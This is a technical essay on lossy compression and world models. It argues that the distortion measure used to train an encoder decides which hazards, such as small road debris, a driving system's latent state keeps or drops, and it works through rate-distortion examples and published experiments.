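# The distortion measure of a compressive encoder as a hidden safety specification

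## Lossy compression, distortion measures and world models

Lossy compression shortens a signal by discarding part of it. Digital photographs, music and video calls depend on it, and so do many robots and driving systems, which reduce each camera frame to a short internal description before they plan. A distortion measure is a function that assigns a penalty to each possible error in the reconstruction, and the compressor discards the information whose loss adds little to that penalty.

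Suppose a driving system shrinks each camera frame to 64 by 64 pixels and then to a few dozen numbers. It was trained to reconstruct the frame from those numbers with as little average pixel error as possible. The road ahead is patched asphalt, and an exhaust pipe is lying in the lane. The reconstructed frame shows the patches in roughly the right shades but omits the pipe. At that distance the pipe covers only four of the 4,096 pixels, so omitting it adds almost nothing to the average error.

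Something close to that invented scene has happened in computer games. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one image compressor on frames from the shooting game Doom and another on frames from a car-racing game. The Doom compressor reproduced the brick patterns on the side walls, which were irrelevant to the task. The racing compressor failed to reproduce tiles on the road, even though the agent earned its points by driving over them.

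If an error measure limits what a machine can react to, then choosing the measure is a safety decision, and arguably a choice of values, since it treats some errors as worse than others. No single paper seems to make this whole argument, but parts of it appear in work on information theory, image coding, robotics and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend).

### Encoders, rate and distortion

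An encoder turns an observation into a shorter description, and a decoder turns the description back into a reconstruction. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the textbook version in the proof checker Lean. The encoder maps a block of n symbols to an index in a list of M reconstructions, and the decoder looks up the reconstruction at that index. The rate is log₂(M)/n bits per symbol, so a list of 1,024 reconstructions for blocks of 100 symbols gives a rate of 0.1.

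When the list is too short to give every block its own entry, some blocks must share an entry, and the decoder cannot tell them apart. The distortion measure d(x, x̂) assigns a non-negative penalty to reconstructing x as x̂. For images, a common choice is the mean squared difference between pixel values. In a learned encoder, the training loss serves as d.

When the source has only a few symbols, d is a small table of penalties. Yan and colleagues work through a source that emits 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The penalty is 2 for turning a 0 into a 1 and 3 for turning a 1 into a 0. If the encoder sends nothing, a decoder that always answers 1 has an average penalty of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and one that always answers 0 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so the best blind guess is 1. If 0 stands for an obstacle and 1 for a clear road, we might raise the penalty for missing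 an obstacle from 2 to 10. Always answering "clear" then has an average penalty of 3.0, while always answering "obstacle" stays at 2.1. The best blind guess is now "obstacle", even though the probability of an obstacle is still 0.3.

The rate-distortion function gives the smallest rate at which an encoder can hold the average penalty to a chosen level:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂) subject to E d(X, X̂) ≤ D

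Here X is the observation, a random draw from the source, and X̂ is its reconstruction. E d(X, X̂) is the average penalty, weighted by how often each pair of original and reconstruction occurs, and D is the chosen upper limit on that average. I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reconstruction carries about the original. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain one bit as enough information to rule out half of the probability. The minimum is taken over all rules p(x̂|x) for turning originals into reconstructions, including random ones.

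An encoder that works on long enough blocks can meet the distortion ceiling D at any rate above R(D), but no encoder can meet it at a rate below that. R(D) falls as D rises, and it reaches zero once D equals the expected distortion of the best blind guess, which was 0.6 in the original example.

The solution of this minimisation shows where d enters. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give the standard result:

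p(x̂|x) = p(x̂) · exp(−β d(x, x̂)) / Z(x, β)

β sets the trade-off between bits and penalty, and Z normalizes the probabilities. A reconstruction becomes exponentially less likely as its penalty grows. It also follows that if two originals have the same penalty for every reconstruction, the optimal encoder treats them identically, even if one shows a child in the road and the other does not.

### What Shannon took as given

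Claude Shannon laid the foundations of this theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). His version of d, the function ρ(x, y), "measures how undesirable it is" to receive y when the sender transmitted x. Shannon takes the statistics of the source and an evaluation of fidelity as given, and derives the smallest rate from them.

Shannon's varied examples include mean squared error, the same error with different weights on different frequencies, and absolute error. For speech he adds an "intelligibility" criterion, the share of words that a listener misinterprets. He had no formula for it, but wrote that the structure of the ear and brain determines it implicitly and that enough experiments could in principle establish it. So even in the founding paper, a measure can come from facts outside the mathematics about who is listening and for what purpose. Shannon also remarks that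 the penalties need not be symmetric, which allows a measure under which missing an obstacle is penalized more than detecting one that isn't there.

Classical theory deliberately leaves the choice of distortion measure d open. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory as setting meaning aside to study the statistical relation between input and output. This is a large part of why the theory is so general, since its theorems cover a vast range of measures without favouring any. Tishby and colleagues nevertheless considered the need to specify d first to be the theory's main problem. The choice "is not part of the theory", they wrote, and an arbitrary choice of measure amounts to an arbitrary selection of features.

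Tishby and colleagues illustrate this with speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and preserves all the words, but it is useless to someone who wants to know who was speaking. Their solution, the information bottleneck, replaces the distortion measure d with a second variable Y that the short description should help to predict. An effective penalty then follows from the statistics that link X and Y. Someone still has to choose Y, and they say explicitly that this choice determines which features count as relevant.

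*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that inverting an image's pixels or rotating it produces a very large error under many natural measures, although in many contexts no relevant information is lost. The driving scene shows the opposite problem, where the measure assigns a tiny penalty to a loss that matters a great deal.

### World models and latent states

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes compression part of the definition. It says that, because computing resources are finite, a world model compresses the way the physical world changes state.

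*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes an agent with a history hₜ of observations and actions up to time t. An encoder φ compresses this history into a latent state zₜ = φ(hₜ), from which the model predicts. The model learns p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next latent state given the current one and the action aₜ. Kim argues that a latent state is better when it keeps what its role requires and discards what interferes, and that holding more information does not in itself make it better.

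Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent has a vision network, a memory network and a controller. The vision network compresses each colour frame from 12,288 numbers to a code of 32. It learns to minimise the squared distance between frames and their reconstructions, plus a term that limits how much information the code can hold. The memory network predicts the next code from the current code, the action and its own hidden state. The controller, which has 867 parameters, chooses steering, acceleration and braking using only the code and the hidden state. Only the controller had access to the reward. The vision network learned from frames recorded during random driving, without any information about the task.

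The controller averaged 906 points over 100 trials when it received both the code and the hidden state. With the code alone, it averaged 632, wobbled, and missed the track on sharper corners.

Newer systems keep much of this arrangement. DreamerV3, the reinforcement-learning system that *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) starts from, combines a recurrent memory with a random code and reconstructs each image from the two together. The driving system in *Latent-WAM* (2026) compresses the views from several cameras into a compact set of scene tokens, and a small decoder produces the planned trajectory from those tokens.

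A planner of this kind computes its action from the latent state: a = π(z). If the encoder maps the frame with the exhaust pipe and the same frame without it to the same z, the planner gives the same action for both. Using a bigger planner or a longer search does not change this. Shannon showed in an appendix that no operation, even a random one, on a received signal can increase the information it carries about the original.

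The planner still has some protection. It can drive slowly everywhere, which guards against debris in general but not against this pipe. The pipe will also fill more pixels as the car approaches, so it may enter the latent state, though possibly too late for the car to brake.

Loss is often partial as well. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026), researchers froze the encoders of three world models and trained new decoders to reconstruct images of robot manipulation scenes. For two of the models, the decoders recovered the broad layout but blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects, even with 24 layers instead of 12. The paper concludes that fine details are "less accessible" in those two representations, which is a weaker claim than that they are absent.

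### Proxies and misspecification

Most of alignment research's vocabulary for objectives that fail to serve their purpose developed around reward functions. A reward function is the numerical score that a reinforcement-learning system learns to increase. Designers who want a clean floor might reward a robot for every gram of dust it picks up. Grams of dust are a proxy, a stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure. The reward is also misspecified, meaning it differs from what the designers would endorse on reflection, because a robot can empty its bin onto the floor and collect the same dust again. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once it is optimised, which can happen in several ways.

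Ha and Schmidhuber measured a case of this. They trained a Doom controller entirely inside a learned simulation of the game, using the number of time steps it survived there as a proxy for survival in the real game. At the lowest setting of the simulation's randomness, the simulated monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did, and the controller averaged 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game it averaged 193, slightly worse than random play at 210. A controller trained in a noisier simulation averaged 918 steps in that simulation and 1,092 in the real game. The scoring rule was sound throughout, and the failure came from the learned model that produced the scores.

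Reconstruction error is a proxy in the same sense. The designers of a driving system care whether the latent state supports safe driving, but they train on pixel error because it can be computed for every frame without human labels. The intended measure, meaning the penalties that the designers or the people affected would endorse on reflection, is seldom written down. Tishby and colleagues had already observed that the "right" distortion measure is rarely available.

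### Three reasons a hazard may be missing

Hazard-relevant detail is information in an observation that changes which actions are safe. A bad distortion measure is only one possible reason for a hazard to be missing from the latent state.

A detail may be missing from the encoding because the sensor never captured it. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives hidden stretches of road and the precise intentions of other drivers as examples of what a vehicle cannot observe. A pedestrian who stands entirely behind a parked van does not appear in the frame, so no choice of the distortion measure d can recover that pedestrian. The car needs another sensor or must drive more cautiously near parked vans.

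*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that the most important events, such as safety-critical failures and rare faults, may never appear in a fixed training set. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, likewise report that rare events and adversarial manoeuvres remain sparse even in large collections of driving logs. An encoder trained on data without an overturned trailer has had no reason to learn a code for one, and it is hard to predict how it will encode the first one it encounters. The obvious remedy is more varied data, but random exploration may not provide it. Ha and Schmidhuber found frames from random play sufficient for their experiments, but pointed out that in harder environments an agent can reach some parts of the world only after it has learned to navigate.

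Finally, the encoder may have dropped the object even though it was in plain view and similar objects were common in the training data. This is the only case that the distortion measure directly causes. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) gives the basic reason, which is that common image losses weigh every pixel error equally, so the penalty for neglecting a small but possibly important part of the scene is "almost negligible". Islam and Huber add that standard benchmarks often mask the problem, because their backgrounds are static and the relevant objects dominate the image. The rate matters too, because an encoder with bits to spare could keep everything, and the choice of measure would hardly matter.

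In practice, the problems of missing data and a badly chosen distortion measure overlap, because the average penalty weights each error's penalty by how often the error occurs in training. Losing an object that appears in one frame in a million, at a penalty of 1,000, adds 0.001 to the average. If the object never appears, no finite penalty has any effect.

Even when the encoder retains the information about a hazardous object, the dynamics model can mispredict what the object will do. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) notes that accurate prediction needs both an encoder that retains the relevant information and a dynamics model that carries it forward correctly. An investigator would therefore look for the object in the raw recording, then for similar objects in the training set, and then for the object in the latent state, before blaming the training loss or the forecast.

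The encoder lost road tiles that were visible on the screen in the racing game, even though its training frames came from the same game. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed the failure to training the encoder on its own, because training without a task gives it no information about which details a task will need. They suggested training it together with a model that predicts rewards, though the encoder may then need retraining for every new task.

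## How the measure decides which details get no bits

An encoder with a limited rate must divide its bits among many details. For independent Gaussian components under weighted squared error, the best division follows an exact rule called reverse water-filling, which gives some details fewer bits than others and some details none.

### Dividing bits among Gaussian components

Suppose each frame consists of several independent components, such as the brightness of the road surface and the height of an object in the lane. Component i follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σᵢ², the average squared distance from its mean. The designers give it a weight wᵢ, and the total penalty is the weighted sum of the squared errors. If the encoder sends nothing about a component, the decoder's best guess is the mean, so the average squared error is σᵢ².

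Bits bring that error down. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* prove that, for any D up to σ², holding the average squared error of one Gaussian component to D takes this many bits:

R = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

Solving for the error gives D = σ² · 2^(−2R), so each additional bit cuts the error to a quarter, from σ² with no bits to σ²/4 with one and σ²/16 with two.

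The encoder should spend its next small slice of rate wherever that lowers the total penalty most. Differentiating wᵢDᵢ with respect to Rᵢ shows that the penalty falls by 2 ln 2 · wᵢDᵢ per bit, which is about 1.39 times the weighted error the component still has. The first slice therefore goes to the component with the largest wᵢσᵢ². Once its weighted error has fallen to the level of the runner-up, the two share further bits, then a third component joins them, and so on until the rate runs out. By then every component that has received bits has the same weighted error, θ. The others started at or below θ and received nothing. In symbols:

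Dᵢ = min(σᵢ², θ/wᵢ)

Rᵢ = max(0, ½ log₂(wᵢσᵢ²/θ))

θ is the "water level". Raising it always raises the total error until every component is under water, so each target for the total error has exactly one water level, as *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) shows in a more general setting.

*Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (Qian, Salehkalaibar et al., 2024) states the rule for components with equal weights and unequal variances. At very low rates, only the component with the largest variance gets any bits, and at very high rates, all components have the same error. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) derives the rule for equal variances and unequal weights, where components below the water level also get no bits. The formula covers both cases because whether a component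 gets bits depends only on the product wᵢσᵢ². Quadrupling a component's weight therefore has the same effect on its share of the bits as doubling its scale.

### One hazard among nine background components

In an example with ten components, nine describe the background and have variance 1 each. The tenth describes a hazard and has variance 0.01, so its typical variation is a tenth as large as theirs. The water level is 0.05.

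With equal weights, each background component gets ½ log₂(1/0.05) = 2.16 bits, for a total of 19.45 bits. The hazard component gets no bits because its variance is below 0.05, so the decoder outputs the hazard's average value in every frame.

If the hazard has a weight of 20 and the total stays at 19.45 bits, its weighted variance is 0.2, which is above the water level. The hazard therefore gets 0.9 bits, and its error falls from 0.010 to 0.003. These bits come from the background, so θ rises to about 0.057. Each background component loses 0.1 bits, and its error rises by about 15%. The table shows results for two more weights at the same total rate.

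| Hazard weight | Water level θ | Bits per background component | Error per background component | Bits for the hazard | Hazard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 2.16 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 2.16 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 0.057 | 2.06 | 0.057 | 0.90 | 0.0029 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 1.94 | 0.067 | 1.94 | 0.0007 |

Raising the hazard's weight from 1 to 5 changes nothing, because even at 5 its weighted variance only just reaches the water level. A designer who tripled the weight and saw no improvement might conclude that weighting doesn't work, when the weight was too small.

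Increasing the bit budget is a poor substitute here for increasing the hazard's weight. With equal weights, the hazard gets its first bits only after θ falls below 0.01, which takes a total of 29.9 bits. The first ten extra bits all go to the background.

A benchmark that ranks encoders by plain squared error would also rank the improved encoder below the one that drops the hazard. The sum of the ten unweighted errors rises from 0.46 to 0.52 when the hazard's weight goes from 1 to 20.

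### Cut-offs in trained networks

Small trained networks show similar cut-offs. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a network to compress 32 artificial features into a layer of eight numbers and then reconstruct them. All the features were equally frequent and equally large, but each one's weight in the squared-error loss was 90% of the previous one's. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the ten with the lowest weights, so the cut-off was roughly a tenth of the largest weight. The code did not specify which features to drop. Because the layer limits dimensions rather than bits, the experiment supports the general pattern but doesn't test the formula.

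The variational autoencoder, the type of encoder in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent, is a closer match. The designer can multiply the information term in its loss by a factor β. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, solved a version with linear encoders and decoders. In their model, a direction in the data drops out of the code when its variance is no larger than β times the noise variance that the decoder assumes. That product acts as the water level, so a designer who raises β to make the code more compact also raises the variance a hazard needs to stay in the code.

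Wang and Ziyin then trained non-linear networks on images of handwritten digits. As they raised β, dimensions of the code shut down roughly as the linear theory predicted, and the generated digits became blurrier and less varied. *λ-VAE* (2026) adds that losing a dimension with very little signal makes no difference to the decoder, and that the working threshold differs between models and datasets.

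Squared error depends on a component's variance and not on its meaning, so the cut-off removes a low-variance component whether it represents noise or a hazard. Wang and Ziyin point out that a partial collapse may be desirable because it can remove noise, which is a fair defence of the cut-off when the low-variance components are noise.

The hard cut-off also depends on using squared error as the only measure. Qian and colleagues added a realism constraint, which requires the reconstructions to have nearly the same statistical distribution as the originals. When both constraints are active, every component gets a positive rate. The case of perfect realism shows why. A decoder that receives no information about the hazard can no longer output its mean and must generate a random value with the right spread, which doubles the expected squared error from σ² to 2σ². From that point, even a little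 information reduces the error steeply. A positive rate may still be far too low to give a planner usable information, and the decoder fills in the missing detail with plausible but invented values.

### A rare yes-or-no hazard

Some hazards are either present or absent. Let a flag equal 1 in the frames that contain a hazard, which happens with probability p, and 0 in all others. Plain error counting gives a penalty of 1 for each wrong flag, whether it is a miss or a false alarm. For p up to one half, Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives the rate-distortion function:

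R(D) = h(p) − h(D) for D ≤ p, and zero for D above p

Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the flag, the average number of bits per frame needed to record it exactly. D is the fraction of flags that the designers allow to be wrong, and h(D) is the number of bits per frame saved by not specifying where those errors occur.

Suppose the hazard appears in one frame in a thousand (p = 0.001). If the designers tolerate errors in 0.1% of frames, the encoder can send nothing and the decoder can always answer "no hazard". That answer is correct in 99.9% of frames but misses every hazard.

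Keeping the flag exactly would have taken only h(0.001), or about 0.011 bits per frame, which is less than a thousandth of the 19.45 bits in the ten-component example. For an hour of video at 30 frames a second, the flag would need about 1,230 bits, or 154 bytes. The encoder drops it because keeping it has no benefit under the distortion measure once the error rate is within the tolerance.

Many learned encoders have no fixed tolerance and instead minimise the rate plus a multiple of the penalty. For them, the formula gives a threshold at D = p, where avoiding errors takes log₂((1 − p)/p) bits per error, or about 10 bits for p = 0.001. If an error adds less to the training loss than 10 bits do, the best encoder still sends nothing about the hazard.

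Now suppose the penalty is c for a miss and still 1 for a false alarm, and the average penalty can be at most 0.01. A decoder that always outputs "no hazard" has an average penalty of 0.001c, which stays within the limit until c exceeds 10. A designer could therefore penalize a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, and the encoder could still send no bits about the hazard. At c = 20, the decoder has to catch at least half of the hazards. The encoder can do this by sending the exact flag for half of the frames and nothing for the rest, which takes about 0.006 bits per frame. For a hazard that appears in one frame in a million, c would have to exceed 10,000 before the same limit required any bits.

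### Frequency, size and weight

In the average penalty, a change in an error's frequency, size or weight can offset a change in another of the three. The hazard component with variance 0.01 might vary slightly in every frame, or it might appear in only one frame in a thousand with a variance of 10, since 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. An encoder that gives each component a fixed number of bits based on its average variance gives the hazard no bits in either case.

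The training distribution is therefore part of the specification. Doubling the share of hazardous frames in the training set affects their part of the average penalty just as doubling their weight would. A company that records mostly motorway driving lowers the effective weight on children crossing residential streets, even if nobody there discussed weights.

For example, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy study how to store a language model's parameters in fewer bits. An error in a parameter matters more if the inputs it multiplies are large, so the importance weights come from statistics of those inputs, which engineers estimate by running the model on sample text. For one set of estimates, they ran Llama-3-8B on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Parameters that matter mainly for other kinds of text would get low weights from that sample, so the rule would describe them coarsely.

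Economists have worked out how frequency trades off against loss for human decision-makers. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's *Inattention to Rare Events* (2014) models an agent who prepares one plan for normal times and one for a rare event, with a limited number of bits for learning the best action in each. The solution is again reverse water-filling, here applied to the product of the probability of the case, the loss from mistakes, and the initial uncertainty about the best action. With three bits in total, a rare event gets none if its product is at most a sixty-fourth of the product for normal times.

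Suppose the rare event is a thousand times less likely than normal times, with mistakes equally costly and uncertainty equal in both cases. The agent then prepares for the rare event only if it has more than about five bits in total. If mistakes in the rare event are instead 250 times as costly, the agent gives that event one of the original three bits. Whenever both cases get some bits, the agent equalises the product of each case's probability and expected loss. The expected loss in the rare event is then a thousand times that in normal times, even if mistakes in the rare event are more costly, so good performance in normal times is weak evidence about performance in the rare event.

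Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply the model to the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, where the staff had to vent a reactor and found that the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. They also find that limited liability, which caps the agent's losses, further reduces preparation for rare events. A training loss that caps the penalty for any single error would probably have a similar effect. Sundaresan (2022), in *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, likewise finds that it is optimal for agents with limited information to ignore events that are sufficiently unlikely.

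These agents have to divide their bits before they know which case will occur. *PrismQuant* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an encoder that first identifies the case, then chooses a description to suit it, and only has to keep its average rate under a limit. The probability of a case multiplies both its contribution to the error and its contribution to the rate, so it cancels, and one water level applies to all cases. A rare case therefore gets as many bits when it occurs as a common case with the same variances. The encoder must also send a label that tells the decoder which case is active.

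For the hazard with variance 10 in one frame in a thousand, the label takes 0.011 bits per frame on average. In a hazardous frame, the component's variance is far above the water level of 0.05, so it gets 3.8 bits, which adds 0.004 bits to the average over all frames. With equal weights and plain squared error, this encoder therefore needs about 0.015 bits per frame to keep a hazard that the fixed allotment drops.

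So rarity alone need not make an ideal encoder drop a hazard. A hazard with a variance of only 0.01 in the frames where it appears would stay below the water level however often it appeared. Rarer cases do take more bits to identify each time they occur, about 10 for one frame in a thousand and 20 for one in a million, but the number of bits grows much more slowly than the rarity.

A world model's design determines whether it can take advantage of this. A fixed-length code cannot use fewer bits on ordinary frames and more on a hazardous one. A flexible encoder can still use the same 32 numbers to describe different things in different frames, if it has learned to recognise the hazard.

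### How far the examples carry over

The Gaussian assumption is the least worrying of the simplifications. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes prove that a Gaussian component needs at least as many bits as any other source with the same variance and permitted squared error, so the formula gives an upper limit on the bits needed for other distributions.

Independence is a less realistic assumption. According to the same notes, even opposite corners of an image can be strongly correlated, and finding a good set of uncorrelated coordinates is the key problem in compressing images and video. With equal weights, engineers can rotate the coordinates until the components are uncorrelated and then apply the rule. Unequal weights complicate this. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) obtains a weighted version of the rule for an observation and the hidden state behind it,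 on the condition that a single rotation makes the components of both uncorrelated.

Correlation can help preserve information about a hazard. If other cars swerve around an exhaust pipe, the bits that describe their positions also carry some information about the pipe. Correlation can also spread that information across many small components, none of which rises above the water level, so none gets any bits.

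The formulas also give limits for long blocks, but a car cannot wait for a long block to end. Krishnamachari's example code for three flags with p = 0.3 uses 0.67 bits per flag, while the limit for the same error rate is 0.48. For the hazard with p = 0.001, a list of all 1,000-frame blocks with at most two hazards has 500,501 entries, so an index into it takes 19 bits, or 0.019 bits per frame. This is well above the limit of 0.011, and the list covers only about 92% of blocks. Each block also lasts 33 seconds at 30 frames a second. Sending a one-bit flag with every frame avoids the delay but uses 88 times as many bits as the limit, although one bit is still only about 5% of the budget in the ten-component example.

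For Gaussian components the loss can be small. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy show that a method that rounds one number at a time comes within about a quarter of a bit per number of the theoretical limit. Their guarantee is for high rates, where every component is well above the water level, so it doesn't cover a hazard just above that level.

Finally, the formulas describe the best possible encoder, which training may not find. Some evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, for an isolated feature active with probability ρ, averaging over the inputs multiplies the training signal to the decoder by ρ, so the same error produces a smaller correction for a rarer feature. The paper proposes a training method that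 divides this factor out.

Bal found a similar problem in a network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was absent from 99% of inputs, about 82% of the features still shared dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. The rare features needed more training, and a researcher who stopped early would have blamed the sharing on a lack of capacity.

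*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that frequent features dominate average squared error, which can therefore be low even when the network reconstructs rare features poorly. It proposes measuring each feature's error over the inputs where that feature is active, then averaging across features, so that a rare feature counts as much as a common one.

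## The distortion measures that world models are trained with

Engineers set a world model's distortion measure when they choose its training loss. Kim orders the usual choices along a spectrum, with models that reconstruct the pixels of each frame at one end, models that predict their own internal codes in the middle, and models that predict only rewards and values near the other end. In models closer to that end, the latent state holds less of the scene's appearance and more of what the task depends on. The latent state can omit a hazard at any point on the spectrum, but for different reasons.

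### Pixel reconstruction

The Dreamer agents are the best-known family of world models that learn by reconstruction. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, write out the loss of DreamerV3:

L = E[ −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ) ]

Here hₜ is the recurrent memory and zₜ is the code for the current frame. The model uses both to predict the frame oₜ, the reward rₜ and a flag cₜ for whether the episode continues. If the decoder assumes a bell curve of fixed width around each pixel value, the first term is the squared pixel error, up to constants. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution over codes inferred from the frame is from the one the model predicted before seeing the frame. This term serves as the rate, and it is large only when the frame contains something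 unexpected.

A 64-by-64-pixel colour frame contributes 12,288 pixel errors to this loss, while the reward contributes one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the training signal from the image grows with the area an object covers, whether or not the object matters for what happens next. Suppose the exhaust pipe differs from the asphalt by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out its four pixels adds 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 to the squared error. Getting the brightness of all the other pixels wrong by 0.01 adds 0.41. Correcting that invisible error in the shade of the road would therefore reduce the loss more than restoring the pipe would.

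Researchers have seen this effect in Atari games. The ball in Pong is tiny, but it is the most important thing on the screen. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports that the ball had little effect on a variational autoencoder's reconstruction loss. A trained agent scored much lower when it played from the reconstructed frames than from the real ones. The remedy was to weight the loss more heavily in the regions that the agent's decisions were most sensitive to. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) describes a more extreme case, in which the reconstructions omitted the foreground altogether and most game states had nearly the same code.

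Some pixel losses train the network to fill in masked parts of the image. This creates another difficulty for small objects, because the mask can cover them completely. In Atari games, objects range from a few hundred pixels down to one or two. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared this kind of training with methods that do not reconstruct pixels. The masked methods did worse in games with small objects and better in games with large ones.

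A large background can also cause a world model to fail to reproduce the agent's own body. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, tested this with two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a one-legged hopper. They placed one of 2,500 grids of randomly coloured squares behind each body. The elapsed time and the agent's previous action fully determined which grid appeared, so the background was intricate and predictable but useless for choosing actions. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the grids very well, but the cheetah became blurred or vanished into the background.

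The table gives average scores over three training runs. DrQv2 has no world model and learns its encoder as part of the policy. DreamerPro is a variant of Dreamer that does not reconstruct pixels. Policy-Shaped Prediction (PSP) is the method Hutson and colleagues propose.

| Agent | Cheetah, normal background | Cheetah, predictable grids | Hopper, normal background | Hopper, predictable grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
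| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 | 867 | 5 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 40 | 890 | 4 |
| PSP | 712 | 383 | 866 | 129 |
| DrQv2 | 736 | 565 | 753 | 210 |

The network's limited size is the more likely cause of this failure, since memorising 2,500 grids takes up capacity that it could have used to model the movement of the legs. The KL term does not explain the failure, because a background that the model can predict adds almost nothing to that term. DreamerPro's result also shows that removing pixel reconstruction is not enough to solve the problem.

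PSP keeps DreamerV3's image loss but multiplies the squared error at each pixel by a weight:

L_image = Σᵢ Wᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

A pixel's weight reflects how strongly the agent's current choice of action responds to that pixel. A separate segmentation model divides the image into objects, and all pixels of an object share their average weight. The final weight is 90% this average and 10% a uniform weight, so that the world model still learns something about the rest of the scene. These are the weights wᵢ of reverse water-filling, but the agent's policy sets them instead of a designer.

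On the cheetah task with grids, the weighting with segmentation raised DreamerV3's score from 158 to 231. PSP also has a component that stops the encoder from storing the agent's previous action, which the model receives anyway. That component alone raised the score to 324, and the two together raised it to 383, so the weighting does not account for most of the gain.

The method is partly circular for hazards. If the policy has never learned to react to debris, debris gets little more than its share of the tenth of the weight that is spread uniformly. The encoder is then only weakly trained to supply the information the policy would need to learn that reaction. Hutson and colleagues describe a similar chicken-and-egg problem early in training, when the policy and the model are both poor, and they use the uniform part of the weight to address it.

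### Prediction in latent space

A second family of models avoids pixels in the loss. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), meaning that it predicts the codes of missing parts of a video instead of their appearance. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give this loss:

L = ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

The encoder E receives x, a video with some patches removed. The predictor P receives E's codes and markers Δ for the positions of the missing patches, and predicts the codes at those positions. The targets are the codes that Ē produces from the complete video y, where Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of E's weights. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the predictions and the targets at the missing patches. The symbol sg means that training does not adjust the targets to make them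 easier to predict. Without such precautions, the encoder could reach zero loss by giving every video the same code.

In the classical theory, d(x, x̂) compares a reconstruction with an original that exists independently of the encoder. The JEPA loss compares one output of the network with another, so it has no fixed external reference for error. If Ē gives the same code to a lane with an exhaust pipe and a lane without one, the loss doesn't penalize mistaking one for the other. A pixel loss would penalize that mistake only slightly, but it would measure the error against the camera image.

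Assran and colleagues intend the model to represent what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and to discard much of the other detail, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. They trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model retained enough information for robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, although the training data included nothing from those robots.

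*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) uses a controlled comparison to support the case for discarding information. The task was to steer a point to a goal, and the observations mixed useful features with nuisance features and random noise. Two models had the same predictor design, but one predicted future codes and the other predicted future observations. The advantage of predicting codes grew with the amount of unpredictable noise and the number of planning steps. It was largest at 25 steps, where the model that predicted observations had become much less successful.

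A feature can be easy to predict but unimportant, such as a background that stays the same throughout a video. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested whether models could encode the position of a moving dot in front of visual noise. All the methods worked well when the noise changed with every frame. When the noise stayed fixed, the JEPA methods failed, apparently because they encoded the noise rather than the dot. Pixel reconstruction still worked with fixed noise up to a moderate strength.

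*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) explains a closely related failure in contrastive models, which learn to tell the true continuation of a recording from false ones. The false continuations usually come from other recordings. A fixed background differs between recordings, so the model can identify the true continuation from the background alone and ignore everything that moves. The paper's remedy is to take the false continuations from the same recording, so that they share the background of the true one.

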